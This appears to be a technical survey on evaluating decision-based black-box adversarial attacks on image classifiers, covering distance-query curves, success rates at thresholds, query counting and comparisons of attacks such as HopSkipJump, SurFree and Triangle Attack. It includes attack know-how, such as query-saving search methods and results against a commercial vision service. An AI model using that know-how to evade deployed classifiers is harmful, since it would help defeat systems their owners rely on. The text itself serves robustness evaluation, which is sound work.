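In their survey, Suya and colleagues conclude that gradient-estimating attacks are better at minimising distance, while gradient-free searches tend to do better under a fixed limit, especially in ℓ∞. They base this on earlier papers rather than their own experiments. They support the fixed-limit claim by citing Square Attack, which uses scores, and RayS, which uses only labels, so the pattern seems to hold for both kinds of feedback.

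Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since RayS and ADBA far outperform the three attacks that estimate gradients. But the norm could explain much of the gap. RayS and ADBA change every value by the same amount, which suits an ℓ∞ threshold, while OPT and Sign-OPT were designed mainly for ℓ2 distance. The results don't show that a gradient-free search would also do better at an ℓ2 threshold.

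In their top-score experiment, Suya and colleagues tested a targeted version of Square Attack, a score-based method designed to start at the clean image. They gave it 100,000 queries and made it start from an image of the target class and move towards the clean one. Ilyas and colleagues' rule for when to shrink the perturbation, a fixed threshold on the loss, didn't work with Square Attack, so Suya and colleagues used a threshold that halves after ten iterations without progress. The adapted attack still mostly did worse than SignFlip, a decision-based attack that doesn't use the score, probably because SignFlip was designed for this kind of search.

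### Choosing between the formulations

An evaluator should choose the formulation based on the question being asked, not on what the model returns. The fixed-limit formulation is enough if a specification sets one threshold, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the question is how often an attacker can meet it within Q queries. This formulation saves queries because the attack can stop as soon as it succeeds.

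If the threshold is uncertain, or if readers may want to apply their own, the minimum-distance formulation is more useful. With ADBA or DPAttack, the evaluator only has to remove the stopping condition and let the attack use the full budget. The attack still reaches a given ε just as quickly, because the queries up to that point are the same. An evaluator who logged a run that stopped at 0.05 can tell when the attack first reached 0.10, but not whether it would have reached 0.03.

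For SimBA, the evaluator has to measure the final distance and count the run as a failure if the distance exceeds the threshold. If the model returns scores, the evaluation should also include a strong decision-based attack, since a real attacker can ignore the scores.

A paper's problem statement may not match the formulation its attack uses. Wang et al. and Guo et al. both state a maximum distance that their algorithms don't enforce during the search. Evaluators should check the algorithm or the code to see whether ε limits each query, only ends the search, or doesn't appear at all.

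## Measuring the distance reached for a given number of queries

Once a decision-based attack has its starting image, an evaluator can stop it after any number of queries and measure how close it has come to the clean image. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, in *SurFree*, do this with the smallest adversarial distance found so far:

δ(Q) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ among the adversarial images in the first Q queries.

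In the run that started from the bus photograph, the distance δ fell from 90 at the first query to 60 at the sixth. Plotting δ against the number of queries gives the distance-query curve.

The curve can only fall or stay level, because it plots the distance of the closest adversarial image found so far. If a published curve rises, it probably plots the distance of the attack's current image instead. In HopSkipJump, for example, the current image can move away from the clean image between rounds.

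δ(Q) is also an upper bound on the true minimum distance. If δ(20,000) is 0.84, the model mislabels an actual image at that distance, and there may be others much closer that the attack didn't find. A small δ therefore proves that a model is easy to fool at that distance, while a large one may only mean that the attack was slow.

The bound assumes that the model always gives an image the same label. Some defences add random noise to the input, so an image near the boundary may get the wrong label once by chance. Since δ is a minimum over thousands of queries, it tends to come from such an image. The evaluator should resubmit the best image several times before trusting its distance.

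### From a query log to a curve

An evaluator can produce the curve as follows:

1. Fix the norm, the pixel scale, the query budget and the values of Q to report, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000.
2. For each clean image, give all the attacks the same starting image.
3. Log every query with its number, the returned label and the distance from the clean image. Measure the distance after any clipping or rounding, on the image that the model actually classified.
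4. Keep the closest adversarial image so far.
5. At each preset Q, take the median and quartiles of δ(Q) over all the clean images.

One run to 20,000 queries also gives the results for 1,000 and 5,000, unless the attack plans its steps around the total budget.

Suppose δ(1,000) is 2, 4, 6, 9 and 60 for five images. The median is 6, the quartiles are 4 and 9, and the mean is 16.2. If the attack had found no adversarial image for the fifth, that image's δ would be infinite and so would the mean, but the median would still be 6. Leaving that image out would lower the median to 5 and the mean to 5.25, making the attack look stronger because it had failed.

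The quartiles show how much the distance varies between images, but they don't measure the uncertainty of the median. With 100 images, the 40th and 61st distances in sorted order give roughly a 95% confidence interval for the median. With 1,000 images, the interval narrows to about the 469th to the 532nd.

### From a single score to a curve

Brendel and colleagues gave each attack one number per model, the median squared distance per image value:

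score = median over images of ‖x′ − x‖₂² / d.

These are their untargeted scores on 250 ImageNet images, in units of 10⁻⁷, where lower is better:

| Attack | Access | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradients | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | gradients | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini and Wagner | gradients | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

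Boundary Attack came second to DeepFool on all three networks and beat the other two gradient-based attacks. The score squares the distance, which exaggerates the differences between attacks. On ResNet-50, DeepFool's score is 25% lower than Boundary Attack's, but its distance is only 13% lower.

Multiplying a score by d and taking the square root converts it back into an ℓ2 distance. For Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 this gives √(150,528 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 0.12, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1. The assumption seems right, because the same conversion gives 0.93 for the Boundary Attack paper's targeted Carlini and Wagner attack on VGG-19, close to the 0.96 that Chen and colleagues report for that attack on ImageNet.

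Brendel and colleagues set no common query cap, so their scores don't correspond to a particular number of queries Q. Their attack used 1.2 million predictions per image on average. The same paper contains the first distance-query curves, which plot distance against model calls for twelve individual images, but it doesn't combine them into a summary at a fixed budget.

Chen and colleagues did. They capped every attack at 25,000 queries and plotted the median distance against queries, with the quartiles as error bars. The table shows their median ℓ2 distances for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images:

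| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Untargeted | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| Untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Targeted | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| Targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump reaches a smaller median distance in every comparison, but the size of its lead depends on the query budget. In the untargeted task, Boundary Attack's median distance is 3.8 times as large as HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries, 14 times at 5,000 and 3.2 times at 20,000. Boundary Attack improved by only 13% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, so an evaluator who stopped at 5,000 might have concluded that it had stopped improving.

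Even the smallest distance in the table is a loose upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance. HopSkipJump's 0.84 is about seven times the 0.12 that Boundary Attack reached on the same type of network with about sixty times as many queries. The two papers used different images, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. In the targeted task, HopSkipJump's 10.95 is more than eleven times the distance that the Carlini and Wagner attack reached.

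The slope at the end of the curve partly indicates this. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's untargeted median distance fell by 63% on ImageNet, so the attack was still improving. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, it fell by only 11%, from 1.67 to 1.48.

### Squared error in BlackboxBench

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng and colleagues plotted the mean squared error between the adversarial and clean images against the number of queries, while holding the success rate at 100%. They ran untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images. At small query numbers, the error fell fastest for CISA, which combines the returned labels with guidance from a surrogate model. RayS and SignFlip also reached low errors quickly. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA, three attacks built on HopSkipJump's framework, also did well and reduced the error at similar rates. The error for OPT and Sign-OPT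 remained high even after many queries.

Mean squared error is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by d, but these attacks were minimizing the ℓ∞ distance, and the two can rank images differently. If an attack moves every value by 0.03, the mean squared error is 0.0009 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.03. If it moves only 1% of the values by 0.2, the mean squared error is 0.0004 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.2. The second image looks more than twice as good on the plot, but its ℓ∞ distance is far above the benchmark's threshold of 0.03.

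The choice of norm can change which starting direction looks better. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* compares the distance to a ResNet-50's decision boundary along different starting directions. In ℓ∞, the mean distance is 0.354 for ADBA's all-plus direction and 0.363 for Gaussian noise. In ℓ2, the means are 114.9 and 49.4, because the all-plus direction moves almost every value by the full amount. Squaring the ℓ2 means makes ADBA's start look more than five times worse, although it is slightly better in ℓ∞, the norm ADBA minimises.

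Part of the benchmark's result survives this problem, since for any image

√(mean squared error) ≤ ℓ∞ distance.

A high squared error therefore guarantees a high ℓ∞ distance, so the poor result for OPT and Sign-OPT stands. A low squared error guarantees a low ℓ∞ distance only for attacks such as RayS that change all values equally, apart from clipping. The fast fall in RayS's squared error is thus good evidence that its ℓ∞ distance also falls fast. CISA's lead on this plot is weaker evidence of a low ℓ∞ distance, although CISA also had the best success rates at the ℓ∞ threshold. Plotting the median ℓ∞ distance would have avoided this problem without extra queries.

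### Flat stretches

A HopSkipJump curve falls in steps because, while the attack estimates a direction, it queries images so close to its current one that δ hardly changes. On the ImageNet input, excluding the queries for the starting image, the second binary search ends at query 153. The attack then submits 141 probes and tests one step, and the next search begins at query 296. A reading at Q = 290 therefore gives the distance reached by query 153, while a reading at Q = 325 includes another full round.

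This matters most at small budgets. The flat stretch before query 296 takes up almost half of the queries made by that point, whereas near 10,000 queries, one round of about 510 probes is only 5% of the total.

Maho and colleagues found that the steps remain visible in an average over 350 ImageNet images because the attack makes its estimates at about the same query numbers for every image. They say earlier papers hid these plateaus by plotting distance against iterations. This criticism doesn't quite apply to Chen and colleagues, who plotted distance against queries, but that kind of plot can also hide the plateaus if it records one distance per round and joins the points with straight lines.

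Their own attack, SurFree, was designed to avoid plateaus by not estimating a gradient at all. Let D be the distance from the clean image to the current adversarial image on the boundary. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction v at right angles to the line from the clean image to the current one.
2. Turn that line by an angle θ towards v, and query the image at distance D cos θ along the new line. If it isn't adversarial, try the same angle away from v.
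3. Try up to three angles in this way, initially 30°, 20° and 10°.
4. If one of the images is adversarial, run a binary search for the largest angle that works. If all six fail, discard v and start again with slightly smaller angles.

In the flat-boundary model, a successful turn of θ reduces the distance from D to D cos θ. At D = 20, a turn of 30° reduces it to 17.3, and one of 10° to 19.7. If the boundary is a straight line within the plane of the turn, the largest angle that works leads to the point on that line closest to the clean image. A failed direction uses only six queries, so δ can fall again soon.

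The choice of random directions greatly affects the distance reached. After 1,000 queries, SurFree reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 17.20 with directions drawn pixel by pixel, and 10.22 with mostly low-frequency patterns in 8 × 8 blocks, similar to those in JPEG compression.

A flat stretch in the distance curve that lasts several rounds is better evidence than a short one that an attack has stopped making progress. But the attack may have stopped at a local minimum, so the evaluator still can't treat the final distance as the true minimum.

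### Crossings

When two attacks' curves cross, the better attack depends on the query budget. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted results, OPT's distance was less than half of Boundary Attack's after 5,000 queries but almost twice as large after 20,000.

Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA, another attack that estimates the boundary's direction. On a ResNet-18, SurFree's distance fell fastest, especially in the first 750 queries, but QEBA's was smaller from around 3,750 queries. At 10,000 queries, the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for a HopSkipJump variant that starts with 10 probes instead of 100, and 4.63 for GeoDA. The best attack therefore depended on the query budget, with SurFree ahead at Q = 1,000 and QEBA ahead at Q = 10,000.

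Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, report mean ℓ2 distances at fixed budgets for 1,000 ImageNet images. These are two of their untargeted results against a vision transformer:

| Attack | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 37.8 | 19.4 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

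The curves cross between 2,000 and 5,000 queries. Ma and colleagues also calculate the area under the distance-query curve, which reduces each attack to a single number. Joining the five points in the table with straight lines gives HopSkipJump an area 11% smaller than Sign-OPT's, which would rank it ahead. Yet Sign-OPT's distance is smaller from 5,000 queries onward and 19% smaller at the end. The area gives a lot of weight to the early part of the run, when distances are large and neither image would be of much use to an attacker. It is a reasonable summary only if one curve lies below the other throughout.

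One reason distance curves cross is that attacks differ in how many queries they use to estimate each direction. Rough estimates use fewer queries and so allow more steps, which helps at first, but they become less adequate as the attack gets closer to the original input. Ma and colleagues found this effect within their own attack, Prior-OPT, which adds directions from surrogate models to the random ones used by Sign-OPT. With fewer vectors per estimate, Prior-OPT did better early in the run and worse later. An attack's default settings may therefore not suit every query budget, and an evaluator whose budget is much smaller than the original paper's should consider retuning them.

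The way an attack uses its surrogates can also make two attacks' distance curves cross. Prior-OPT measures the boundary distance along each surrogate direction with a full search, so it can give more weight to the better directions. The related Prior-Sign-OPT tests each direction with one query. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4 with two surrogates, Prior-OPT had the smaller mean distance at 2,000 queries, 42.6 against 49.4. At 20,000 queries, Prior-Sign-OPT had the smaller mean, 10.8 against 18.0.

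### The effect of the starting image

An attack that starts closer will usually have a lower curve at first, however good or bad its search is. Ma and colleagues tested this by running Prior-OPT both from the best of 100 random directions and from a start produced by a white-box attack on a surrogate model. Against the vision transformer, with one surrogate, the white-box start reduced the mean distance by 32% at 1,000 queries, 7% at 5,000 and 4% at 10,000.

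Against Inception-v4, the surrogate start was 33% closer at 2,000 queries (a mean distance of 12.2 against 18.1) but 13% farther away at 10,000 (4.5 against 4.0). A nearby start can evidently lead to a worse part of the boundary, though the experiment doesn't show why this happened on this model. A comparison at a small query budget therefore partly measures the effect of the starting point.

The starting point still affects results on individual images when every attack uses the same one. Maho and colleagues used a common start and show three examples. On a photograph of a chickadee, SurFree reached a distance of 0.9 after 1,000 queries with the label "American dipper", another bird, while QEBA was still at 20.8 with the label "stingray", kept from the random start. On a king penguin, QEBA got closer, reaching 2.6 against SurFree's 5.4. Maho and colleagues note that QEBA often keeps the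 starting label and sometimes ends in a local minimum far from the best solution. An evaluator with enough queries can repeat each attack from several starts and report how much δ varies, which the quartiles over images don't show.

### Mean or median

Chen and colleagues report median distances, while Maho and colleagues and Ma and colleagues report means, and this choice can change the ranking. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* compares a starting direction made of long runs of equal signs with one based on randomly coloured squares. The runs have a smaller median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary (0.072 against 0.083) but a larger mean (0.108 against 0.091), because they work better on a typical image but much worse on some difficult ones.

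Squaring the distances makes the mean even more sensitive to such images. In the example with distances of 2, 4, 6, 9 and 60, the last image accounts for 74% of the sum of the distances and 96% of the sum of their squares.

 

The median has the opposite weakness, since it wouldn't change if the two largest distances were ten times as large. Squaring the distances doesn't change which image has the median one, so Brendel and colleagues' median score can be converted back into a median distance. The square root of a mean squared error, however, is not the mean distance. For the five images, that root is 27.3, while the mean distance is 16.2 and the median is 6. An evaluator who has logged δ for every image can report the median, both quartiles and a high percentile such as the 90th to show how the attack does on difficult images as well as typical ones.

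## Success rates at a threshold and the queries needed to reach it

Suppose a system's owner decides that a change of up to 8/255 in any pixel value would go unnoticed. The owner then wants to know for how many images an attacker can find an adversarial version within this threshold, ε, and how many queries that takes. Most decision-based attacks don't use ε to guide their search, but an evaluator can apply it to their results afterwards.

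Write δᵢ(Q) for the smallest adversarial distance that the attack has found for image i after Q queries. Two measures follow:

S(ε, Q) = the share of images with δᵢ(Q) ≤ ε

Tᵢ(ε) = the first Q at which δᵢ(Q) ≤ ε

S is the success rate, and Tᵢ(ε) is the number of queries the attack needs to reach the threshold ε on image i. Since δᵢ never rises, it is at or below ε after Q queries exactly when Tᵢ(ε) ≤ Q. The success rate after Q queries is therefore also the share of images on which the attack reaches the threshold in at most Q queries.

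### Reading both measures from one log

An evaluator only needs the queries at which the distance reached a new low. For one image, these might include:

| Query | Smallest ℓ2 distance so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 900 | 4.8 |
| 2,600 | 2.9 |
| 14,000 | 1.4 |

This image passes ε = 5 at query 900, ε = 3 at query 2,600 and ε = 2 at query 14,000. It had not passed ε = 1 when the run ended at query 20,000. The success rate for a threshold and a budget Q is the share of images that have passed that threshold by query Q, so one run per image gives the rate for every threshold and every budget up to the cap. If the attack stops at a preset ε, as ADBA does, the log covers only that threshold and larger ones. If the attack finds no starting image for an input, that input stays in the total as a failure.

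Thresholds in two norms need two separate records, because the closest image so far in ℓ2 may not be the closest in ℓ∞.

If the published median distance δ(Q) is below ε, the attack has succeeded on at least half the images within Q queries. In the untargeted ImageNet results of Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance was 2.30 after 5,000 queries, so its success rate at ε = 3 was at least 50%.

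### From success rate to accuracy

Chen and colleagues plot success rates against the distance threshold at fixed query budgets. In their untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of images after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate.

They convert a success rate into the model's accuracy under attack with

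accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − S).

If a model labels 94% of clean images correctly, an attack with a 70% success rate leaves an accuracy of 94% × 0.30, or about 28%. The same model would look much more robust under Boundary Attack at 1,000 queries. With that budget, the attack's median distance on the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 0.127, about four times the threshold, so it had succeeded within the threshold on at most half the images, and the accuracy would be at least 47%. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's real robustness at ε, and with a weak attack or a small query budget, this limit can be far above the real value.

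The formula assumes that the evaluator attacked only images that the model labelled correctly. It also works only for untargeted attacks. If a targeted attack fails to make the model label a tiger cat "bus", the model may still have mislabelled it as a lynx. Yuan and colleagues report that their targeted attack succeeded on 5.7% of images against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks. An untargeted attack would be easier, so the model wouldn't necessarily keep 94.3% of its accuracy.

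### Triangle Attack at three thresholds

*Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports success rates at three thresholds. Like SurFree, the attack searches by rotating the line from the clean image to the current adversarial one.

In Triangle Attack, the clean image, the current image and the candidate form a triangle. Let D be the current distance, β the angle at the clean image and α the angle at the candidate. By the law of sines, the candidate's distance from the clean image is

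D × sin(α + β) / sin α.

With α = 90° this equals D cos β, the same as in SurFree. Triangle Attack lets α vary between about 84° and 96°. At D = 20 and β = 30°, the candidate's distance is 18.3 at the lower limit, 17.3 at 90° and 16.3 at the upper limit. A larger α brings the candidate closer but makes it less likely to be adversarial, so the attack raises α after each success and lowers it slightly after each failure.

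Each round uses a random plane built from low-frequency patterns. The attack tries a small β in both directions and abandons the plane if both fail. Otherwise, it uses a few queries to look for a larger β that also works. The attack doesn't return to the decision boundary after each round. When Wang and colleagues added a binary search to do this, the success rate fell because the search used queries that the attack could have used to try new planes.

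They measure distance as the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the ℓ2 distance divided by √d. On the 224 × 224 input, their thresholds of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 correspond to ℓ2 distances of 38.8, 19.4 and 3.9. These are some of the success rates within 1,000 queries for 200 ImageNet images on a ResNet-18:

| Attack | RMSE ≤ 0.1 | RMSE ≤ 0.05 | RMSE ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 83.0% | 51.0% | 12.5% |
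| Sign-OPT | 84.5% | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| GeoDA | 99.5% | 90.0% | 30.5% |
| SurFree | 98.5% | 87.0% | 36.0% |
| Triangle Attack | 100% | 94.0% | 51.5% |

The last three attacks have nearly the same success rate at the loosest threshold, which is also of little practical interest because it allows a change of about 25/255 in every value. At the strictest threshold, Triangle Attack leads SurFree by 15.5 percentage points. With 200 images, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so this lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT are far too small to rank them.

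The ranking of GeoDA and SurFree depends on ε. GeoDA is ahead at ε = 0.05 on four of the five models Wang and colleagues tested, but SurFree is ahead at ε = 0.01 on all five. The differences are small, though their pattern across models suggests they aren't just noise.

Much of Triangle Attack's success comes from its use of low-frequency patterns. When Wang and colleagues ran it directly on pixel values, the success rate at the 0.01 threshold fell from 51.5% to 3.0%.

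A larger budget changes the result at the strictest threshold, 0.01. With up to 10,000 queries, Triangle Attack failed to reach a 60% success rate, while attacks that estimate a gradient went well beyond that. Wang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that switches to gradient estimation after 2,000 queries. It reached 95% after 7,000 queries, while the best earlier attack reached 92% after 9,000.

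### Averages and failed images

Queries to threshold are harder to average than distances, because some images never pass. Suppose five images pass at 400, 900, 2,600 and 14,000 queries and never, with a cap of 20,000. The same log gives very different summaries:

| Summary | Cap of 20,000 | Cap of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Mean over successes | 4,475 | 1,300 |
| Mean with failures counted at the cap | 7,580 | 2,780 |
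| Median over all images | 2,600 | 2,600 |

Lowering the cap to 5,000 queries cuts the mean over successes from 4,475 to 1,300, although the attack submits the same queries up to that point. The mean falls because the slowest success becomes a failure and drops out of the average. The mean can also get worse when the attack improves. If a better version also solved the fifth image, at query 18,000, the mean would rise from 4,475 to 7,180.

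Counting each failure at the cap avoids this second problem, because the mean would then fall from 7,580 to 7,180. But this mean is only a lower bound on the true one, since a failed image would have needed more queries than the cap allows. It also depends on the cap, so it is only useful for comparing attacks with the same cap. The median over all images, with failures ranked last, doesn't depend on the cap as long as more than half the images pass.

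The targeted CIFAR-10 results of Yuan and colleagues show how much this matters in practice. They used ε = 0.03 in ℓ∞ and a cap of 5,000 queries. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean with failures at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 38.9% | 1,664 | 3,702 |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 2,556 | 3,734 |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 2,568 | 3,310 |
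| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 1,628 | 2,269 |

RayS appears to need 35% fewer queries than Bounce, another recent decision-based attack, when only successes are counted, but it needs 12% more when failures are included. RayS succeeds quickly on some images and fails on most of the rest, so its mean over successes reflects only the quick ones.

A median over successes has the same weakness. For HopSkipJump, Yuan and colleagues report a median of 2,466 queries, but only 31.8% of all images had passed by 3,000 queries. The median over all images must lie between 3,000 and 5,000. For RayS, they report a median of 1,302, although fewer than half the images passed at all. They warn that these figures should be read together with the success rate.

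They also report two measures that include the failures. One is the number of queries needed to reach a chosen overall success rate. GuidedRay needs 951 queries to reach 30%, and Bounce needs 2,133. At 50%, this measure would be the median query count over all images.

The other is the area under the curve of success rate against queries, divided by the cap. An image that passes at query T adds to the curve from T up to the cap, so

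area = 1 − (mean with failures at the cap) / cap.

For GuidedRay, this gives 1 − 2,269/5,000 = 0.546, which matches the area Yuan and colleagues report. The area and the capped mean therefore always rank attacks in the same order, and reporting both adds no information beyond reporting one.

### What papers count as a success

Two success rates are comparable only if they use the same definition of success. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) classify definitions by which of three conditions they include: the model must give the wrong label, the attack must stay within a query limit, and the image must lie within a distance limit. Of the seven decision-based attack papers they classified, only those on QEBA and SurFree applied all three. They marked the RayS paper as having no query limit and the HopSkipJump paper as having no distance limit.

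These labels simplify what the papers report. Chen and colleagues also give success rates for HopSkipJump at distance thresholds. But the warning is sound. Mahmood and Rathbun compare a 92.2% success rate for Square Attack with 100% (98% in their results table) for ZO-ADMM, another score-based attack. The ZO-ADMM rate has no distance limit, so it doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is stronger.

In a decision-based attack, the model mislabels every image that counts towards δ, so the median distance is the threshold at which about half the attacks succeed, provided that failures count as infinite distances. Mahmood and Rathbun also object that a median distance does not show how many images fooled the model, but this is too strict for decision-based attacks.

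*BlackboxBench* appears to count a decision-based attack as successful only if its adversarial image is within a distance limit. Its supplement sets limits of 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 3 in ℓ2 for all attacks in the main comparison, although an earlier passage defines the success rate by the label alone. Under that definition, an attack would succeed as soon as it had a starting image. But in one test against defended models, OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, and three attacks based on HopSkipJump succeeded on only about 40% of images. Failure to find a starting image could hardly explain such low rates.

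In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, an attack that reaches the query cap counts as a failure, and the query averages leave failures out. They found that targeted attacks needed about as many queries against adversarially trained models as against an ordinary ResNet-50, but succeeded much less often. Adding random noise to each input mainly raised the number of queries. Leaving out failures affects their conclusion that the two defences resist attacks in different ways.

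Adversarial training does lower the success rate, but the query counts are similar partly because they leave out failed attacks. Suppose successful attacks average 10,000 queries against both an ordinary and an adversarially trained model, with success rates of 90% and 40%. If each failure counts as 100,000 queries, the benchmark's cap for targeted attacks, the means become 19,000 and 64,000. By that measure, adversarial training also greatly increases the number of queries attacks use.

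Zheng and colleagues partly allow for failures when they compare model architectures, by dividing the average queries by the success rate. In the five-image example, this gives 4,475/0.8, or about 5,600. The attacker actually uses 37,900 queries to get four successes, or 9,475 per success. The ratio is too low because it counts a failed image as using the average number of queries for a success, when a failure uses the whole budget.

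### How one pair can reverse a ranking

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, set out to explain why papers with correct results can disagree about which attack is better. For example, they compare two white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, the Basic Iterative Method and the Momentum Iterative Attack. The curves of success rate against distance cross near a 100% success rate. The momentum attack is better at thresholds below the crossing and worse above it, so two papers that each chose one threshold could reach opposite conclusions. Wu and colleagues found similar crossings for score-based and decision-based attacks.

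The crossing between Boundary Attack and OPT in Chen and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet results is a decision-based example. It reverses the ranking between these two pairs of threshold and budget:

| Pair | Boundary Attack | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 20, Q = 5,000 | median 31.95, at most half succeed | median 13.91, at least half succeed |
| ε = 3, Q = 20,000 | median 2.71, at least half succeed | median 5.26, at most half succeed |

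A paper that reported only the first pair would favour OPT, and one that reported only the second would favour Boundary Attack.

The query budget alone can also change how attacks rank. In Yuan and colleagues' targeted CIFAR-10 test, RayS succeeded on 14.1% of images within 1,000 queries, ahead of Bounce at 10.8% and HopSkipJump at 8.7%. By 5,000 queries, RayS was last of the three at 38.9%, behind Bounce at 69.5% and HopSkipJump at 51.8%.

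Wu and colleagues propose comparing attacks over a stated range instead of at one point. The evaluator divides the range into parts, keeps the best result in each part and calculates the area under the resulting curve. For decision-based attacks, they plot distance against queries, so a smaller area is better. Readers can see which range was chosen, but a different range can still produce a different winner. By default, Wu and colleagues fit a fifth-order polynomial to the points, but an evaluator with a full query log doesn't need this and can use the measured curve.

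They also let each attack use its best settings in each part of the range. This is reasonable if the attacker can test settings on a copy of the system, as Wu and colleagues assume. An attacker who has to test them on the real target would use queries on every trial, and the comparison would have to include those queries.

### Choosing the pairs to report

Yuan and colleagues report success rates at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, but use only one threshold for each dataset. The ImageNet threshold is 0.2 in ℓ∞ (51/255), more than six times the common threshold of 8/255. GuidedRay's 40.2% success rate at that threshold is therefore weak evidence of how often it could produce a change that people wouldn't notice.

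GuidedRay and the attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* both search by reducing the distance to the decision boundary, so a single run that continues past ε would also give success rates at smaller thresholds. Comparing attacks at a few thresholds and query budgets, chosen before the run, would show whether their ranking depends on the threshold or the budget.

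Wang and colleagues give a small grid of this kind for Tencent's commercial image-recognition service. They attacked 20 images and counted the successes after 200, 500 and 1,000 queries:

| Attack | RMSE ≤ 0.05 | RMSE ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6 / 6 / 8 | 2 / 5 / 6 |
| QEBA | 11 / 11 / 12 | 3 / 8 / 9 |
| GeoDA | 13 / 14 / 14 | 3 / 7 / 12 |
| SurFree | 12 / 12 / 13 | 5 / 8 / 10 |
| Triangle Attack | 15 / 17 / 17 | 8 / 12 / 13 |

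Triangle Attack leads for all six pairs. Wang and colleagues report that it succeeded on more images within 500 queries than the best earlier attack did within 1,000. This is true at 0.05, by 17 to 14, but at 0.01 it only ties with GeoDA, with 12 images each. The order of GeoDA and SurFree changes between pairs, by only one or two images out of 20, so these results can't rank them.

At the looser threshold of 0.1, Triangle Attack succeeded on 17 of 20 images within 200 queries, and the count was still 17 after 1,000. An evaluator should examine the remaining three individually, because the attack may have failed to find a starting image for them, in which case a larger budget might not help.

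## What counts as a query and what it costs

A limit of 1,000 queries is fair only if, for every attack, each image the target model classifies counts as one query. Duwe, Münz and Hoos count queries this way for their attack DACES in their 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*.

### Counting rules

| Event | Queries to count |
|---|---|
| Testing a possible starting image | 1 per image |
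| One step of a binary search, or one step-length check | 1 |
| A candidate that the attack rejects | 1 |
| A batch of n images | n |
| Submitting the same image again | 1 each time |
| Reusing a label from the attacker's own log | 0 |
| A restart on the same clean image | carry on from the previous total |
| Running a surrogate model | 0, but report it separately |

An evaluator can apply most of these rules by putting a counter in the function that sends images to the target. The same function should stop sending images once the budget runs out, because a program that checks the budget only between rounds could exceed it by almost a whole round of queries.

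Queries used to find a starting image count toward the budget because the attack can't begin without one. For Prior-OPT's random start, Ma and colleagues use the best of 100 random directions. Even at one query per direction, that would use a tenth of a 1,000-query budget. In DACES, the initial search is part of the main loop and uses the same budget.

Leaving out binary searches and step-length checks would distort comparisons even more. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found that measuring distances to the decision boundary took 98% of OPT's queries, 64% of RayS's and 7–8% of HopSkipJump's. To reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 on ImageNet, OPT needed 9,731 queries, more than five times HopSkipJump's 1,752. Without the distance searches, the totals would fall to about 195 and 1,630, and OPT would seem to need only about an eighth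 as many queries as HopSkipJump.

Rejected candidates count as queries because the attacker needed the model's label to reject them. In the invented run that started from a bus photograph, the attack submitted six images and kept four. Counting only those four would leave out a third of the queries, and the error would be largest for attacks that guess often and usually fail.

Sending images in a batch reduces communication, but the model still has to classify each one. For the same reason, an iteration count can't replace a query count. DACES generates 23 candidates in each iteration. At first it queries the model on only the candidate closest to the clean image, then on six candidates, and near the boundary on all 23. A thousand iterations could therefore take from about 1,000 to 23,000 queries.

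Providers charge similarly. Under Yandex Cloud's *Pricing for Vision*, each image in a request is billed as a separate unit, and a repeat request for the same image is charged again. If a model always gives an image the same label, the attacker can store the label instead of querying again. If the model adds random noise to its input, another query may return a different label, so the attacker has a reason to pay for it. Queries that the evaluator makes only to check the final result belong in a separate total, unless the attack uses the replies to choose its image.

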